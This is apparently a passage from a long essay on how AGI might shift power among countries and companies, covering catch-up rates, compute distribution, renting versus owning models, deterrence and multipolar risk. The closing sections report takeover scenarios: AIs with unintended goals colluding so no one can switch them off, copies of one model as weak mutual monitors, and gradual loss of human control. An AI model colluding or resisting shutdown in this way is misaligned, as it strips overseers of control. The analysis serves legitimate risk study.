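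An equation from Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, helps to show what this depends on. Gan, an economist, studies how long the United States and China could keep an agreement to pause AI development. In his model a follower makes progress at the speed

*a* + *δG*

where *a* is the progress it makes through its own research, *G* is its gap behind the leader, and *δ* is how quickly it learns from the leader. A follower far behind has more to learn, so it advances faster. If the leader moves at a steady speed *ν*, the gap settles at

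*G* = (*ν* − *a*) / *δ*

In the simplest version of Gan's example, a follower six months behind gets about 80% of its progress by learning from the leader. If everyone moves at the old pace, this means *a* = 0.2 and *δ* = 1.6, with time measured in years and the gap in old years. Each year, the follower makes 0.2 old years of progress on its own and 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 by copying, which adds up to the leader's speed of 1.

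The table shows where the gap settles once the leader moves ten times as fast. These figures come from a new calculation using Gan's equation, not from his own results.

| | Copying stays at the old speed | Copying becomes ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Follower's own research stays at the old speed** | 6.1 old years (a lag of 7 months) | 0.6 old years (22 days) |
| **Follower's own research becomes ten times as fast** | 5 old years (6 months) | 0.5 old years (18 days) |

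How far behind a follower ends up depends almost entirely on how fast it can copy. If it can copy ten times as fast, it ends up only 22 days behind, even if its own research doesn't speed up at all. If its research speeds up tenfold but it copies no faster than before, it is still six months behind.

Gan took the lag and the catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the 80% isn't a measurement. The equation also assumes that a follower always learns more when it is further behind. Bostrom suggests that a follower may learn less once the gap is very wide, much as a cyclist loses shelter from the wind by dropping too far behind another. The follower may be unable to use the leader's latest methods if they depend on chips or earlier inventions that it doesn't have, and its copying would then slow down.

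The same equation implies that a leader that pauses to make its AI safer has more time than the lag suggests. In Gan's example, a follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch up if the leader stops work altogether. As the follower gets closer, it has less to copy and must rely more on its own slow research.

The agents that leaders sell and the methods they publish speed up everyone's research at about the same time, while an unreleased model speeds up only its owner's. The more of the speed-up that comes from unreleased models, the further the followers fall behind.

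### Growing past everyone else

A country might also come to dominate without any military advantage, just by growing its economy faster than everyone else. Tom Davidson examines this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), setting aside the chance that other countries would go to war to prevent it.

In recent history economies have grown exponentially, doubling about every thirty years. If the US economy is eight times the size of Britain's and both grow at the same rate, it will stay eight times the size. AGI could change this because AI and robots can do work that now needs people. A country could use its output to build more AI and robots, which would produce more output and let it build still more. Growth would then get faster as the economy got bigger. Davidson notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth by much.

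He describes such growth with the equation

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

where *Y*₀ is the size of the economy at the start, *t* is time and *k* sets how strongly size feeds back into growth. An economy that follows this equation grows at a rate of *kY*, so doubling its size doubles its growth rate. The table shows two economies with *k* = 0.01.

| Year | Smaller economy | Larger economy | Ratio |
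|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 20 | 1.25 | 3.33 | 2.7 |
| 40 | 1.67 | 10 | 6 |
| 49 | 1.96 | 100 | 51 |

The smaller economy follows the same curve as the larger one, always fifty years behind, and reaches a size of 2 in year 50. The equation makes the larger economy infinite in year 50, so it can only describe growth until physical limits slow it down.

Trade is the first difficulty Davidson considers. Countries that trade share in each other's growth, so the relevant size is that of the whole trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if it stopped trading, the other countries could form a bloc and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output. Davidson thinks the United States could reach that share. Britain's share of the world economy grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If the ratio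 of American output to everyone else's, now one to three, also grew eightfold, the United States would have about 73% of world output. The United States and its allies already have more than half.

No country is self-sufficient. Making an advanced chip takes machines from the Dutch company ASML and many other steps spread around the world, and a country that cut itself off would have to recreate all of them. Davidson imagines that a sudden break would reduce output to a third everywhere, which would leave the leader's share unchanged. With growth so fast, the leader might recover in a year or even a few weeks. It could also separate gradually, or threaten a break to get better terms. But assuming equal losses seems too favorable to the leader, since a single country makes fewer of the things it needs than the rest of the world does.

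Davidson finds the third objection, that followers can grow faster by copying, the most convincing. Japan and China did this in the twentieth century. A leader that wanted to prevent it would have to stop spies and hackers, keep others from training models on its AI's outputs, and stop anyone abroad from taking apart its robots and phones to copy them. Its own companies would make this harder because they would want to use their AI abroad. AI would be most profitable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are in other countries.

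In his example, an American AI tells German workers how to use their existing factories to build advanced robots. If several American companies compete to sell this service, the Germans keep much of the profit. Either way, the robots are in Germany and can build the next generation there. The US government could ban such sales, but a ban would cost its companies a lot of money and might hand the business to Chinese ones.

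The last objection is that people might refuse to join a bloc for fear that it would later split and leave them out. Suppose a hundred people have equal shares of the economy. Fifty-one of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, but then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. Davidson doesn't think this fear would stop everyone. Members of a bloc might share an ideology, such as a belief in democracy, that made a later split unlikely. And if the bloc is a single country, its government can prevent half the economy from breaking away.

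He tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks this would most likely happen if the United States and its allies extended their chip export controls in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. It could also happen through a coup by a small group that used obedient AIs to run the government and the economy.

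A lead gained in this way could still be temporary, because the leader would eventually run out of things to invent and the others would catch up. The leader might make its advantage permanent by claiming energy in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country with 90% of the world economy could take a similar share of the solar system's energy while it was ahead, and keep it after the others had caught up in technology.

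Davidson also thinks it unlikely but surprisingly plausible that a single company could outgrow the world. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, and then more than half of the world's factories, machines and other physical capital, which are worth about $400 trillion in total. If it acquired $1 trillion of this capital nine months before a competitor caught up, and its machines doubled in number every month, it would have $512 trillion by the end. When he wrote the essay, Davidson expected physical capital to take about a year to double just after AGI, which would leave the company with less than $2 trillion. He later added that faster doubling was more plausible if AI had first gone through a period of very rapid self-improvement.

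### Whether copying speeds up too

Kokotajlo thought Davidson gave far too much weight to diffusion. In an exchange of comments, he repeated his 2019 point that people leak, spy and take products apart at a human pace. If one country's progress were a hundred times as fast as normal, its competitors' engineers would still need months to work out how a new product was made, and by then it would be obsolete. Spying would also get harder, because AIs would replace the human employees who might be bribed. He thought even a small country could outgrow the rest of the world if it had a big enough head start and nobody attacked or blockaded it.

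Davidson asked why copying should be any slower than inventing. Someone copying a product starts with more clues than its inventor had, and AI can help with copying as well as inventing. In an economy growing a hundred times as fast, new goods would also reach other countries much sooner.

Davidson had assumed that a follower such as Germany would have an American or Chinese superintelligent AI to do its copying, while Kokotajlo had assumed that only the leader would have one. Kokotajlo agreed that if Germany, France and Brazil all had such AIs of their own, copying might speed up nearly as much as invention.

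They then discussed a follower with an AI six months behind the leader's. Kokotajlo cited *AI 2027*, a scenario he helped write, in which a project six months behind still has an AI worse than the best human researchers when the leader's AI is making research on algorithms a hundred times as fast. Davidson calculated that six months in such a takeoff might be worth a millionfold difference in effective compute, which he compared to having a thousand times as many researchers, who also think four times as fast and are much cleverer. He conceded that a follower using its weaker AI to copy the leader could well be too slow.

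But Kokotajlo saw two ways for followers to recover. Rapid improvement in software might run out, and a follower such as Germany would then soon have an AI about as good as the leader's. If building robots and factories took many more years, Germany would still have time to catch up. He expected industrial growth to start earlier and go faster, so the leader would already have more than half of the world's useful industry.

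The other way is for the follower to rent the leader's own AI. If two American companies with equally good AIs compete for customers, either would willingly help a German firm copy a product that a third company invented. A monopolist would have no such incentive, particularly if it had invented the product itself. Firms like ASML might also bargain for a large share of the profits, since they could wait a few months and deal with the next company to develop a similar AI. Kokotajlo thought a superintelligent AI would find a way around them, for example by hiring away their staff or buying from their suppliers.

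Neither fully persuaded the other. Davidson thought the outcome depended above all on how far AI could improve through software alone, how quickly robots could then multiply, and how long one company or country had the only superintelligence. A leader partly controls the last of these, because it can decide whether to rent out its best AI and what customers may do with it. To stay ahead, it could extend today's restrictions on distillation to cover copying its chips, robots and medicines.

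## What an AGI is worth to those with less computing power

Two governments with the same AGI can get very different amounts of work out of it. Premise 5 is that the owners of AGIs have comparable power and check one another. Comparable power is doubtful even if every owner has identical weights, because an owner's compute limits how much its copies can think and write in total each day.

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* converts OpenAI's computing power into an equivalent number of human workers. In 2025 OpenAI used the equivalent of about 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips to run its models, and GPT-5 produced perhaps 19 trillion tokens a day. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute goes through about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so GPT-5's daily output would match that of about 80 million people. But on METR's software tasks, GPT-5 needed 100,000 to 1 million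 tokens for work that takes a person an hour, which implies only 2.4 to 24 million workers. Combining the two methods gives a best guess of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The estimate covers only tasks that AI could already do.

Owners also have to choose between running many copies and letting each one think for longer. Reasoning models do better on hard problems when they use more compute, but Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, points out that if each task takes a hundred times as much compute, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. Running the first AGIs might even cost more than employing the people they could replace. A thief who stole the weights of such a model would avoid the cost of training it, but would still have to pay the larger cost of running it at scale.

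### A million copies against ten thousand

Two hypothetical countries, North and South, each have 30 million people and the same AGI. North has enough compute to run a million copies at once, and South has enough for ten thousand. Epoch AI's best guess implies about 15 workers per chip. At that rate, North would need about 70,000 H100s and South fewer than 700, though an AGI might need far more compute per copy than GPT-5 did.

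Ten thousand AGIs would be a large research staff, about as many people as Epoch AI guesses all the frontier AI companies together employed in 2025. But they would be too few to give every citizen much help. If the copies work at human speed around the clock, North can give each of its citizens 48 minutes of an AGI's time every day, enough for a private lesson or a long talk with a doctor. South can give each citizen only 29 seconds, so it would have to ration its copies.

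The difference matters much less when one good answer is enough. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) contrasts mathematics with Go. Go players compete with each other, but a theorem stays proved once anyone has proved it. In October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems it had given to a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the compute for each result at very roughly $100 to $1,000. Even if each failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, each success would have cost about $1,000 to $11,000 in total, which South could easily pay.

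Some answers take much more work. In September OpenAI put roughly 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and within about a week it had proved that the equations can break down in finite time. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports a cost in the "millions of dollars". South could match that effort by assigning all of its copies to it, while North could run a hundred such projects at once. If North published its proofs, South could use them for free, but South would have to make for itself any discoveries North kept secret, which might include a new weapon or a better way to train AI.

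Many discoveries depend on trying a large number of ideas. If each attempt has an independent chance *q* of success, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The table assumes that every copy makes one attempt.

| Chance that a single attempt succeeds | South (10,000 attempts) | North (1,000,000 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | over 99.99% | almost certain |
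| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1% | 9.5% |

Both countries solve the easiest problem and will probably fail at the hardest, so North's extra copies matter most for the one in between. If a round of attempts takes a day, South needs a hundred days to make as many as North makes in one. The formula overstates North's advantage, because copies of the same model tend to have similar ideas and make similar mistakes.

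North also has to recognise which attempt succeeded. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) explains that a computer can check a program or a mathematical answer in milliseconds for a fraction of a cent. For work without a definite right answer, people or a large model have to judge each attempt, which is slow and expensive. Generating a million drafts of a proof is therefore useful if software can find the correct one, but it is much less useful for a foreign policy, because most of the drafts would go unread.

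North could instead run 10,000 copies, the same number as South, and give each a hundred times as much compute. By Ord's rule of thumb, a tenfold increase in the compute used to run a model is worth about as much as a fivefold increase (10^0.7) in its training compute. A hundredfold increase would therefore make North's copies perform like a model trained with about 25 times as much compute. In the earlier worked example, where the leader's effective compute grows twelvefold a year, that is worth nearly sixteen months of progress. Two countries with identical weights could therefore have AGIs that differ in intelligence as well as number.

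Ord expects extra thinking to help most with tasks that take people a long time and require methodical reasoning. Many techniques stop improving beyond some amount of compute, although by 2025 OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much as the company's smallest reasoning model.

In a conflict, a larger budget would help with some kinds of work more than others. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compares AI agents on two security tests. On Cybench, a set of hacking problems, agents succeeded more often when they could spend more. On BOTS, which involves investigating attacks from a company's records, spending more did not meaningfully improve results, and the best score came from a model that cost less to run than several others. So South might analyse North's attacks about as well as North could. But South would also need to find the holes in its own software before North did, and North's extra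 compute would give it an advantage in that search.

### Who has the compute

The gap between the United States and China is much smaller than the gap between North and South. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips China makes itself. The ratio is about seven to one. All other countries share the remaining 18% or so. A country with 0.7% of the world's compute would be in South's position relative to the United States.

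These figures may miss some of the compute China can use. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent over the internet, and puts the total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents (with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million), about an eighth of the world's supply. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, roughly a third of all the compute in China.

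China's own chip industry is unlikely to close the gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. A country that can't buy newer chips will fall further behind in the number of AGI copies it can run than in raw compute. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that in the year to mid-2026 the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while raw compute grew 2.6-fold, largely because newer chips are much better at this work.

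Ownership is even more concentrated among companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Google alone has about a quarter. These companies rent much of their compute to others, so the largest users are not always the largest owners. The table gives estimates from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) for five leading AI developers in December 2025.

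| Developer | Compute in use (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

None of these developers has even three times as much computing power as the next, so their AGIs could well be comparable. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute, and SpaceX now rents out some of its compute to Anthropic and Google, its competitors. A bank or a car maker could rent compute too. It would need only money to run as many copies of an AGI as a rival, provided someone was willing to rent it the chips.

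### Money, organisation and habit

Compute determines how much work an AGI can do, but people still have to put the work to use. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that whether a country benefits from a military innovation depends on how much the innovation costs and how much the armed forces have to reorganise to use it. Expensive innovations favour rich countries. Cheap ones that require new training, careers and ideas about how to fight favour whoever can change, possibly a newcomer. Horowitz expects organisations to adapt more easily if they are young, experiment a lot and define their purpose broadly.

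Aircraft carriers required both money and reorganisation. Britain had the first carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but the Royal Navy continued to treat battleships as its main weapon, and by 1941 the American and Japanese navies were better at carrier warfare.

Applied to AGI, the theory suggests that North keeps an advantage, because running a million copies is expensive even after training has become cheap. But North could waste this advantage. An army that uses a million AGIs only to write reports that nobody needs may gain less than a more flexible army that uses ten thousand to plan its supplies and repairs.

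Jeffrey Ding makes a similar case about whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He thinks general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, matter more to a country's rise than dominance of the newest industries, which is the common explanation. These technologies improve work in many industries, but the benefits take decades to arrive and go to the country that spreads the technology most widely. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in synthetic dyes, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy. Ding attributes this to the use of machine tools across American industry and to a large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers who could use them.

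Experts disagree about which country this favours today. Those consulted for *AI and Geopolitics* (Pavel, Ke et al., 2023) thought China was unlikely to make the breakthroughs but might be better than the United States at building AI into its workflows and weapons. Ding has argued that China is weaker at spreading technologies than at inventing them. China's six leading AI companies earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, which fits Ding's view. However, many Chinese models are free to download, so revenue understates their use.

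The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this reasoning to AI in general. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) separates inventing AI methods from developing products, first using those products, and slowly reorganising work around them. Progress at one stage doesn't remove the limits on the next. When factories first got electricity, many owners replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little. The big gains came about forty years after the first power stations, when factories had a motor for each machine, new layouts and retrained workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to take decades as well, especially in fields such as medicine, where mistakes are dangerous and regulators require evidence.

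If they are right, it would matter little who built AGI first, because the first builder would get only a small part of the benefit before others had an AGI too. This argument reaches the same conclusion as the five-premise argument, but doesn't assume that AGI owners would have comparable power. It suggests they wouldn't, since some countries and companies are much better than others at changing how they work.

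AI researchers also seem to expect a long delay between ability and use. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of them in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. It is hard to see why employers would wait 69 years to use such machines. The answers depend partly on how the questions were worded, and the respondents may not have thought about the two forecasts together.

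### Whether an AGI could do the adopting

Unlike an electric motor, an AGI could redesign a factory, because by definition it can do the work of the engineers, consultants and trainers who help organisations change. It could also take over many office jobs without the employer having to reorganise first, since it could read the same emails and use the same software as the person it replaced. Epoch AI adds that millions of copies could learn from their work and share what they learned, which would let them pick up missing skills much faster than people do.

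Some groups have already adopted AI very quickly. Mathematicians acknowledged using AI in 4% of their new preprints in April 2026 and 25% in August. In 6% of the August preprints, they credited AI with a substantial part of the research. At OpenAI, researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, was recently doubling about every month. But neither group had to redesign a factory or persuade a regulator, and software can check a lot of their work.

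Even in mathematics, people have had trouble keeping up with checking AI's results. Of OpenAI's 372 results, 42% came with a proof that a computer had fully checked. But four days after the release, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the computer versions were of the same problems as the originals. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen others.

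*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that this problem will get worse, because the supply of AI labour grows with compute while human oversight doesn't. AI can check AI, but if both have the same blind spots, the checks will seem more reliable than they are. A shortage of supervisors would narrow the gap between North and South. If North has 50,000 people who can supervise AGIs and each can keep up with ten, half of its million copies have nobody to check their work. South needs only 1,000 such people to use all of its copies, so North's advantage falls from a hundred to one to fifty to one. North could skip the checks and accept more mistakes, as a government at war might well do.

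A new ability can also take a while to affect ordinary people. Polls by Epoch AI and Ipsos in June and September 2026 found no detectable rise in the share of US adults who had experienced a cyber incident since Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, one of the models good at hacking. Three months is a short time, and companies may have used the same models to improve their defences.

All of this evidence comes from systems that still need people for part of the work. A true AGI would remove many of the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, especially in businesses that exist mostly on computers. Hospitals, courts and armies would change more slowly, because people there have to decide how far to trust it, and industries that need new machinery would change more slowly still. Countries that give AGIs authority early would gain on those that hesitate, as long as the AGIs deserve the trust.

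### Owning, renting and buying shares

South could rent more copies than the 10,000 it can run itself. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator's $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* gives an idea of what that might cost. Peter Steinberger, an engineer at OpenAI, ran about 100 coding agents for a month and used $1.3 million worth of access at list prices, or about $13,000 per agent. At that price, South could rent another 90,000 copies for a month-long emergency for about $1.2 billion. Renting a million, the number North has, would cost $13 billion a month.

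Renting lets South pay only for what it uses and switch to a better model as soon as one goes on sale, but South could lose access. The table compares the main possibilities.

| Arrangement | What South gets | What South keeps if the other side ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Its own weights on its own chips | 10,000 copies of a model that slowly becomes outdated | All of it, since nobody else can end it |
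| Its own weights on rented chips | As many copies as it can pay for | The weights |
| A rented AGI | As many copies of a recent model as the supplier allows | Only the work already done |
| Shares in the company that owns the AGI | Dividends and votes | Whatever compensation it can obtain |

Rented chips are less secure than they look, because a government can interfere with them as well as with rented models. The United States already restricts the supply of chips to foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies.

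A sensible compromise would be for South to rent most of its AI and keep its own copies ready for the power grid, hospitals and defence. Losing the rented AGI would then be expensive but not disastrous. Owning data centres might also make a cut-off less likely. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* argues that foreign companies and governments will hesitate to restrict a continent's access to AI if it owns a meaningful share of the world's compute. That could work for Europe as a whole, but a country with 700 chips has little to bargain with.

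The last row of the table comes from *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025). It proposes that people and governments everywhere buy shares in one or more private companies that build AGI, instead of each country building its own. In its most detailed example, a single American company sells shares around the world, and each foreign country can own up to perhaps 20%. The United States and cooperating governments might help the company with subsidies and restrict its competitors' access to chips.

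Profits and control need not go together. Bostrom suggests several classes of share that pay the same dividend but carry 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each. Anyone could buy the one-vote shares, while the others might be open only to citizens of countries that accept certain rules on AI. Suppose the company issues a billion one-vote shares and ten million thousand-vote shares. If South buys 200 million of the one-vote shares, it gets almost 20% of the profits but less than 2% of the votes.

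For most countries this would still be better than an AGI owned by the US government. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, and the other 96% would have no stake in such a project. Bostrom compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. World share ownership scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, while a project owned equally by all Americans and by nobody else would score 0.96.

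But shares don't entitle anyone to use the AGI. The host government could forbid the company to sell its best AI abroad, or even to the host country's own citizens, and a foreign shareholder would then receive dividends but no copies. The host might also tax away the profits or seize the company. To discourage this, Bostrom suggests treaties, data centres spread over several countries, and a system that lets several foreign governments together shut the data centres down. As a last resort, a country that hosted one of the data centres could seize it, and would then have its own copy of the AGI if the weights were stored there and it could access them.

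Whether shares are a good substitute for having an AGI depends on what a country wants. If AGI creates enormous wealth, even a small stake might pay for everything South's citizens need. Bostrom points out that this doesn't satisfy people who care about having more than others, and national security often depends on having more than rivals do. South might be many times richer than before and still unable to defend itself against North. He therefore expects rival states with enough resources, such as China, to go on building their own AGIs, even if they owned a lot of shares and trusted the United States to respect their property.

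## Whether many AGIs would keep one another in check

Owners of AGIs don't need equal power to restrain one another. France has a few hundred nuclear warheads and Russia has several thousand, but a Russian government that attacked France would still risk losing its largest cities. Premise 5 could therefore hold even if compute were very unequal, as long as each owner could hurt the others badly enough to deter an attack.

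Coalitions could also hold back a leader. If five companies each have a fifth of the world's AI capacity, one that tries to dominate faces rivals with four times its capacity combined. Coalitions of countries would currently be less effective against the United States, which has more than twice as much AI compute as all other countries together.

Spreading AGI among many owners might also protect against mistakes. If there is only one AGI, a reckless decision by its owner or a flaw in the AGI's goals could be impossible to reverse. If there are many, the others might notice the problem and still be strong enough to respond.

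### Nuclear weapons after AGI

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that nuclear powers could still destroy one another. To escape retaliation, an attacker with an AGI would have to destroy nearly all of its enemy's weapons at once, or shoot down nearly every missile. It could never test such an attack under real conditions. The defender could add decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, and find other ways to deliver a bomb. So even a country that AGI had made far richer and better armed couldn't safely invade a nuclear power.

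Nuclear deterrence protects nine countries and perhaps their allies, but not companies or other countries. It also deters only the gravest threats, since no government would start a nuclear war because a rival's economy was growing too fast.

Even if Fearon is right about the weapons, governments could still panic. Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe. A government that wrongly thought its rival was about to disarm it might strike first.

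### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a different kind of deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expect that any great power would sabotage a rival's attempt to build a superintelligence that the rival could use to dominate everyone else. If every government knew this, none would dare to make such an attempt. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

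A government whose spies discovered a dangerous project might begin by secretly sabotaging a training run. If the project continued, the government could move on to open cyberattacks, then to bombing data centres, and finally to threatening targets unrelated to AI. One possible trigger for sabotage is thousands of AIs doing AI research without human involvement. To make accidents less likely, the proposal includes agreeing on the steps of escalation in advance, letting inspectors into data centres, and building them far from cities.

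Critics doubt that governments would know when to act. Satellites can spot a data centre but not a better algorithm. According to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior US policymakers and possibly the intelligence agencies. A government might bomb a harmless cloud-computing project or miss a real breakthrough. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) adds that there may be no clear threshold for action, because a model trained for ordinary programming also gradually gets better at AI research. Inspections would help, but MIRI sees a circular problem in which a government needs a believable threat to win the right to inspect, and needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

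They also doubt that sabotage would work. Developers can restart a spoiled training run from a saved copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In war games described by MIRI, American and Chinese teams regularly sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed them but never stopped them. If developers learned to keep hackers out, governments could threaten only missile strikes, a situation *Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls dangerously unstable. RAND's Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, says that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other country without nuclear weapons.

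Even a working threat might not deter anyone. A government would lose its project whether it gave it up out of fear or carried on and was attacked, so it may as well carry on and hope to finish first. Wildeford is also sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. He and Oscar Delaney have questioned whether either country could get far enough ahead to justify such measures, given that the two countries are only months apart.

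Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most of these dangers come from the race itself. They argue that governments will spy on and sabotage each other's projects with or without a plan, and that agreed steps would make this less likely to end in war. They also think a threat can work without an exact trigger. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, and nobody has tested what would count as sufficient. Delay would be useful too, since the scheme only has to last some years, until governments can verify each other's promises.

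Their reply gives good reason to expect sabotage, but much less reason to think the threat of it would keep the peace. Mazarr also questions whether the moment MAIM is designed for will ever come. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, sooner in some fields than in others, so no single advance would give one country control. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely, avoid falling far behind, and make their infrastructure hard to disable. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise put surviving the transition ahead of winning the race. Jackson (2026) thinks countries that handle accidents and misuse well might even gain an advantage by doing so, in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*.

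MAIM fits a world of two rivals much better than it fits the opening scenario. Two owners form one pair, ten form 45, and fifty form 1,225, and a misunderstanding within any pair could start a fight. Companies such as car makers also have no spies or bombers with which to threaten sabotage. And if sabotage did work, the great powers could use it to stop weaker countries from getting an AGI.

### When attack is easier than defence

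Some abilities help defenders more than attackers. A software company whose AI finds a security hole can fix it once and send the fix to every customer. But a hospital may take months to install the fix, and an attacker needs only one hospital that hasn't. Defenders could be worse off in biology, because someone with an engineered virus has to succeed only once, while they have to develop a vaccine, manufacture it and get it to billions of people.

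If defence is easier than attack, additional owners do little harm, because each can protect itself and an attacker can't do much damage. If attack is easier, every new owner adds to the risk of disaster. Suppose each owner independently has the same small chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, on purpose or by accident. The formula for North's and South's attempts at a discovery then also gives the chance that at least one owner causes a catastrophe.

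| Owners | Yearly risk if each has a 1% chance | Yearly risk if each has a 0.1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 63% |

If AGI has a hundred owners instead of ten, each owner has to be about ten times as careful for the world to be equally safe.

The threat of retaliation can lower the risk from governments, which have territory and people to lose. It does little against a small group that nobody can find or that doesn't care whether it survives. Fearon thinks AGI would damage security most by giving individuals and small groups the means to make biological, chemical and radiological weapons. He worries less about war between great powers.

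### How competitors could lose control

In *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, a 2015 survey, Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy argue that people might voluntarily hand control to AIs because their competitors do. A bank that has a person check every trade will lose money to one that lets its AI trade in milliseconds. An army whose drones wait for permission to fire may lose to one whose drones don't. Armies might at first require a person to approve each attack, then have the person only watch and intervene if something goes wrong, and eventually find that the fighting moves too quickly for anyone to do so.

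In this scenario, owners could hand control to their AIs without trusting them very much, if they feared their rivals more. The competition that is supposed to stop any one owner from dominating also puts owners who keep people in charge at a disadvantage. Miles Brundage writes in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that AI companies are already cutting corners on safety because of competitive pressure.

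Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) describes how this could go wrong in an economy where no AI rebels. Companies buy software that recommends more profitable decisions. They gradually let it make the decisions, because companies that do so respond faster and strike better deals. Automated companies in mining, construction and energy then begin to trade mainly with one another. Their business becomes too complicated for their boards or regulators to follow, and people depend on it too much to shut it down. The companies keep growing and use up things that people need but machines don't, such as farmland, clean water and eventually oxygen. If one company stops, another takes over its business.

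One objection is that an AI that served its owner would warn them. Shareholders don't want to suffocate, and they could ask their AI where this was leading. But a warning might not be enough. A fishing crew may know that the fleet is emptying the sea, and also that if they stay in port, other boats will catch the fish. A law that binds everyone would solve the problem, so Critch's story depends on governments losing the ability to pass or enforce one.

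AIs with different owners might also work together against people. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario called "The AGI Coup", in which companies rush superhuman AIs into chip design, programming and the armed forces. The AIs have goals their makers didn't intend, and they coordinate to pursue them. By the time people notice, too much depends on the AIs for anyone to switch them off. Pavel and colleagues cite early experiments suggesting that language models can collude, but acknowledge that their scenario goes far beyond the evidence.

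AGIs may be able to collude more easily than one would expect from the number of owners. Only ten companies build models near the frontier, so a German bank and a Brazilian ministry could well be running copies of the same model. Having one copy monitor the other would be a weak safeguard. Both would also share any hidden flaw, which weakens the claim that having many owners protects against any single mistake. Owners would be safer using AIs from several developers to check one another, though developers that distil each other's models may also copy some of their flaws.

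*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) concludes that AI would be the only winner of an unchecked race. Aguirre thinks AGI would absorb its owners' power rather than add to it. This claim goes further than the evidence so far, but if he is right, a balance of power among owners would do them little good.

### Whether one power would win in the end

Tomasik thinks a balance among comparable AIs could eventually end with a single agent or stable alliance controlling everything, because an AI, unlike a human ruler, could make its subordinates want to obey.

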